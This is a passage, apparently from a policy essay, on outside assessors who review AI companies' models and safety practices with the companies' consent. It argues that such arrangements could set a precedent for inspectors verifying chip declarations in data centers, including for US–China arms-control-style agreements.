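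These assessors examine models and safety practices, and their access depends on the companies' continued consent. They don't verify a national declaration of chips, and the Chinese government has little reason to rely on reviewers an American company has chosen. The arrangements could still set the kind of limited precedent Baker recommends. If outsiders can work inside these companies for several years without leaking secrets, it will be harder to argue that an inspector counting chips in a data center is an unacceptable risk.
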